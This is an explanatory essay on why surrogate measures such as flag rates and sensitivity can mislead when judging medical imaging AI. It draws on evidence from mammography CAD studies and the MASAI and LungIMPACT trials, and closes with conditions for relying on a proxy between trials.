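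This failure is easy to miss because a flag is informative about an individual patient. When the software in that example works properly, about one flagged woman in nineteen has cancer, compared with about one unflagged woman in 1,500. Extra heartbeats were a warning sign too, but reducing their number did not save lives. With marks, it isn't even clear whether more or fewer would be better.

Sensitivity is a better surrogate than the marker rate because it depends on the marks being correct, at least for whole cases. But it does not measure whether the radiologist needed the mark, whether anyone acted on it, or whether earlier treatment changed the outcome. The history of mammography software shows how much can go wrong at these later steps.

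### Older computer-aided detection in mammography

The FDA approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammography in 1998, and Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, raised its payments for CAD in 2002. Radiologists used CAD for less than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001 and for 74% of those in the Medicare population by 2008, according to Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*.

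Yee, in *Breast CAD's effectiveness questioned again in new study*, traces the dispute over its value to a 2007 study led by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis. His team linked 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities in three states to cancer registries. Seven of the facilities began using ImageChecker between 1998 and 2002, and their results changed as follows:

| | Before CAD | After CAD |
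|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |
| Invasive cancers detected per 1,000 | 2.98 | 2.63 |
| Non-invasive cancers detected per 1,000 | 1.17 | 1.57 |

The increases in recalls and biopsies were much too large to be due to chance. The evidence on sensitivity was weaker, because only 156 women screened with CAD had cancer. Fenton's team estimated that a study would need about 750,000 mammograms to determine whether CAD changed sensitivity.

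Fenton, Abraham and colleagues (2011) studied a larger sample of film mammograms in *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice*. The sample contained 1.6 million mammograms from seven states, according to Yee (2011) in *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows*. CAD was again associated with lower specificity and a lower positive predictive value, while sensitivity for invasive cancer was similar with and without it. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, the invasive cancers found with CAD were no more favourable in stage, size or spread to the lymph nodes than those found without it.

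A third study by Fenton's team, of 163,099 women aged 67 to 89 in Medicare, was slightly more favourable to CAD. Yee reports that the odds of being diagnosed with non-invasive cancer were 17% higher at sites with CAD, while the rate of invasive cancer was the same. Invasive cancers at these sites were somewhat more likely to be at stage I. That could mean earlier detection, but the women there also had more follow-up mammograms, ultrasound scans and biopsies. Many non-invasive cancers in women of this age would never have caused harm, so finding more of them is not clearly a benefit.

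Much of this evidence came from film mammograms and from radiologists who were new to the software. Lehman and colleagues compared digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, 495,818 read with CAD and 129,807 read without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, specificity was 91.6% and 91.4%, and the detection rate was 4.1 cancers per 1,000 in both groups. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD made no difference.

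Radiologists may differ in skill, so the researchers also looked at 107 radiologists who had read mammograms both with and without CAD. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without it. This suggests that CAD may have caused some radiologists to miss cancers, but Lehman and colleagues advise caution because it is a subgroup result. The radiologists did not choose at random when to use CAD, and they read only about 12% of these mammograms without it.

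### Why marking many cancers did not help

In a San Francisco hospital practice, CAD marked most cancers, but radiologists had usually found them already. Nine radiologists recorded their opinion of each mammogram before looking at the CAD marks. AuntMinnie's *Breast CAD put to the test in high-volume community practice* reports the results for 105,336 mammograms. CAD marked 307 of the 341 cancers detected, or 90%. The radiologists had already found 298 of those 307, so CAD added only nine.

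Nine extra cancers amount to fewer than 0.1 per 1,000 mammograms, and the detection rate was 3.2 per 1,000 both before and after the practice introduced CAD. The recall rate rose from 5.8% to 6.5%, or about 760 additional recalls. If CAD caused all of them, the practice recalled about 84 more women for each extra cancer that CAD helped detect.

Laboratory tests made CAD look better than it would in screening because a much larger share of their cases were cancers. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases, including earlier mammograms of 31 women who later had an interval cancer. With CAD, they identified the cancer in 42.1% of readings instead of 32.2%, but they also recalled healthy women in 23.9% of readings instead of 16.9%. This was about two additional false recalls for each additional detection. If the same changes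 occurred at a screening prevalence of 0.6%, there would be about 117 additional false recalls for each additional detection.

The marks were also too common to be very informative. CAD marked 82% of the healthy cases in that test. Lehman and colleagues calculate that even if CAD raised sensitivity by 20%, the most optimistic estimate, radiologists would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find one additional cancer. After dismissing so many, a radiologist may easily dismiss the useful mark too.

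The absence of a mark could also harm patients. Lehman and colleagues cite a large reader study in which radiologists were less likely to report a visible lesion without calcifications if CAD had not marked it. A product can therefore mark nine cancers in ten and still do harm if radiologists look less carefully at the areas it leaves unmarked.

The value of the marks also depends on what the software replaces. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) describes a British randomised trial that compared one reader using CAD with the usual two readers. The single reader with CAD detected 87.2% of cancers, and the two readers detected 87.7%. Recalls were slightly more common with CAD. CAD did little to help American radiologists who already read alone, but it might have saved a second reader's time in Britain.

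### MASAI and interval cancers

Current AI has stronger evidence in its favour, mainly from the Swedish MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main outcome. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI-supported group, one radiologist read examinations that the software, Transpara 1.7, scored from 1 to 9, and two read those it scored 10. The software also showed them its marks.

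The trial measured interval cancers because radiologists might have caught some of them at screening. It was designed to show non-inferiority, defined as an interval cancer rate in the AI group no more than 20% higher than the control group's.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
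| Interval cancers larger than 2 cm or more advanced | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below the limit of 1.20, so the trial met its aim. The trial did not show that AI lowers the rate, because the interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* overstates the result by reporting that AI "reduces" later diagnoses by 12%.

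AI-supported screening also detected more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0, and cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. That position paper describes finding the extra cancers as a probable benefit because most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

Higher sensitivity is weaker evidence of benefit than it appears, because it can rise without any fall in interval cancers. Even if the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000 women, detecting 6.4 cancers per 1,000 instead of 5.0 would have raised sensitivity from 74% to 78%. More than half of the measured improvement therefore came from detecting more cancers at screening. The AI group had 1.4 more screen-detected cancers per 1,000 women but only 0.21 fewer interval cancers. Some of the remaining extra cancers would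 probably have been found at the next screening round, and some might never have caused symptoms. A lower cancer rate in the AI group at the next round would suggest that many of them were found earlier rather than overdiagnosed.

Interval cancers are a surrogate for deaths and serious illness, which MASAI was not designed to measure. But they are much closer to those outcomes than a marker rate is, and the trial compared real care with and without AI. The result supports replacing some second readings with AI in a programme like Sweden's. It doesn't show how much of the effect came from the marks and how much from choosing which examinations got two readers.

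### LungIMPACT and faster reports

A British trial of chest X-ray software shows that faster reports do not necessarily lead to faster diagnosis. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes the LungIMPACT trial, which analysed 93,326 X-rays that family doctors had requested at five NHS trusts. The software, Qure.ai's qXR, analysed every X-ray, and radiologists could always see its results. On randomly chosen days, it also flagged suspicious X-rays in the worklist so that staff could report them first.

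| Median time from X-ray | Without prioritisation | With prioritisation |
|---|---|---|
| To the report | 47 hours | 34.1 hours |
| To a CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| To the start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Only the time to the report differed significantly. The stage of cancer at diagnosis was also similar in the two groups. Many of the CT scans were unrelated to the X-ray, which explains why the median wait for a scan was longer than the wait for a cancer diagnosis. Among scans done within 14 days, the median wait was eight days in both groups.

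A reduction of 13 hours is small compared with the weeks patients wait for scans and appointments. In an earlier study by members of the same team, radiographers reported X-rays immediately and sent patients for a CT scan on the same day, which cut the median time to diagnosis from 63 days to 32. In LungIMPACT, same-day scans were rare in both groups, with 88 on prioritised days and 84 on the others. Woznitza and colleagues suggest that hospitals lacked the capacity to report immediately and organise the next tests.

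With 558 lung cancers, the trial's confidence interval still allows for a 17% shorter time to diagnosis, or about a week. The trial also compared waiting times only among people who had a scan. In the published counts, 3.4% of patients in the prioritised group had a CT scan within 14 days, compared with 3.0% in the other group. This difference would be statistically significant in a simple test that ignored the trial's randomisation by whole days. Any extra early scans did not visibly speed up diagnosis.

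Correct marks alone would not have been enough to benefit patients. The software reported some abnormality in 503 of the 558 patients with lung cancer (90%), although not always at the site of the cancer. The radiology report was normal in 53 of these patients, and their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days when the software and the report both identified an abnormality. Some of the 53 might have been diagnosed sooner if a radiologist had acted on the software's finding, but only a few of the cases reviewed so far were definite errors by the reader.

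Acting on every finding would also create a lot of work. Experts reviewed 26,505 X-rays on which the software and the report disagreed, and found nothing that required action in 21,511 (81%) of them. That leaves 4,994 actionable cases. The trial's abstract gives 6,750, but that figure includes 1,756 X-rays that nobody reviewed.

LungIMPACT tested prioritisation only. Radiologists had the software's results in both groups, so the trial cannot show whether seeing them helps patients.

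### Using a proxy between trials

Manufacturers have good reason to use proxies between trials. MASAI needed more than 100,000 women and took almost five years from the first enrolment to the main result, so a manufacturer can't repeat such a trial every month, or even for every software version. If a scanner upgrade triples the flag rate, as one did in Scotland, the manufacturer needs to know within days, and a trial that ended years earlier can't show this.

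Luis and colleagues make a similar argument for automatic monitoring. They expect it to warn a hospital before patients come to harm, whereas audits and user feedback may be too slow. Their FAMOS study did not test whether the warnings prevented harm.

A proxy is most useful when a trial has already shown a benefit and the manufacturer wants to know whether the conditions of that trial still hold. A past trial and a stable marker rate together support continued use if the following conditions are met:

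- The trial showed a worthwhile result for the same use. A steady flag rate for qXR is no argument for prioritising lung cancer X-rays, because the trial found no benefit to preserve.
- The software version and threshold are the same as in the trial, or the manufacturer has compared the old and new versions on the same images. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* did this for MASAI's Transpara 1.7 and the newer version 2.1. Such a comparison shows which examinations would get a second reader, but not how radiologists would respond to different marks.
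- The hospital uses the results in the same way. MASAI does not directly support using Transpara in an American clinic where one radiologist reads every mammogram, because the clinic has no second reading to replace.
- The patients and scanners resemble those in the trial, and the baseline for the marker rate comes from the trial or from a period of similar, verified performance.
- Regular audits confirm that the marks are still correct, since a steady rate can hide a loss of sensitivity.
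- Radiologists and hospitals still respond to the marks as they did in the trial. In mammography, a hospital can check its recall and biopsy rates, and for chest X-rays it can check how long patients wait for a CT scan.

A manufacturer that wants to rely on an old trial can check the last condition only if hospitals agree to share figures on recalls, biopsies and waiting times along with the diagnoses.
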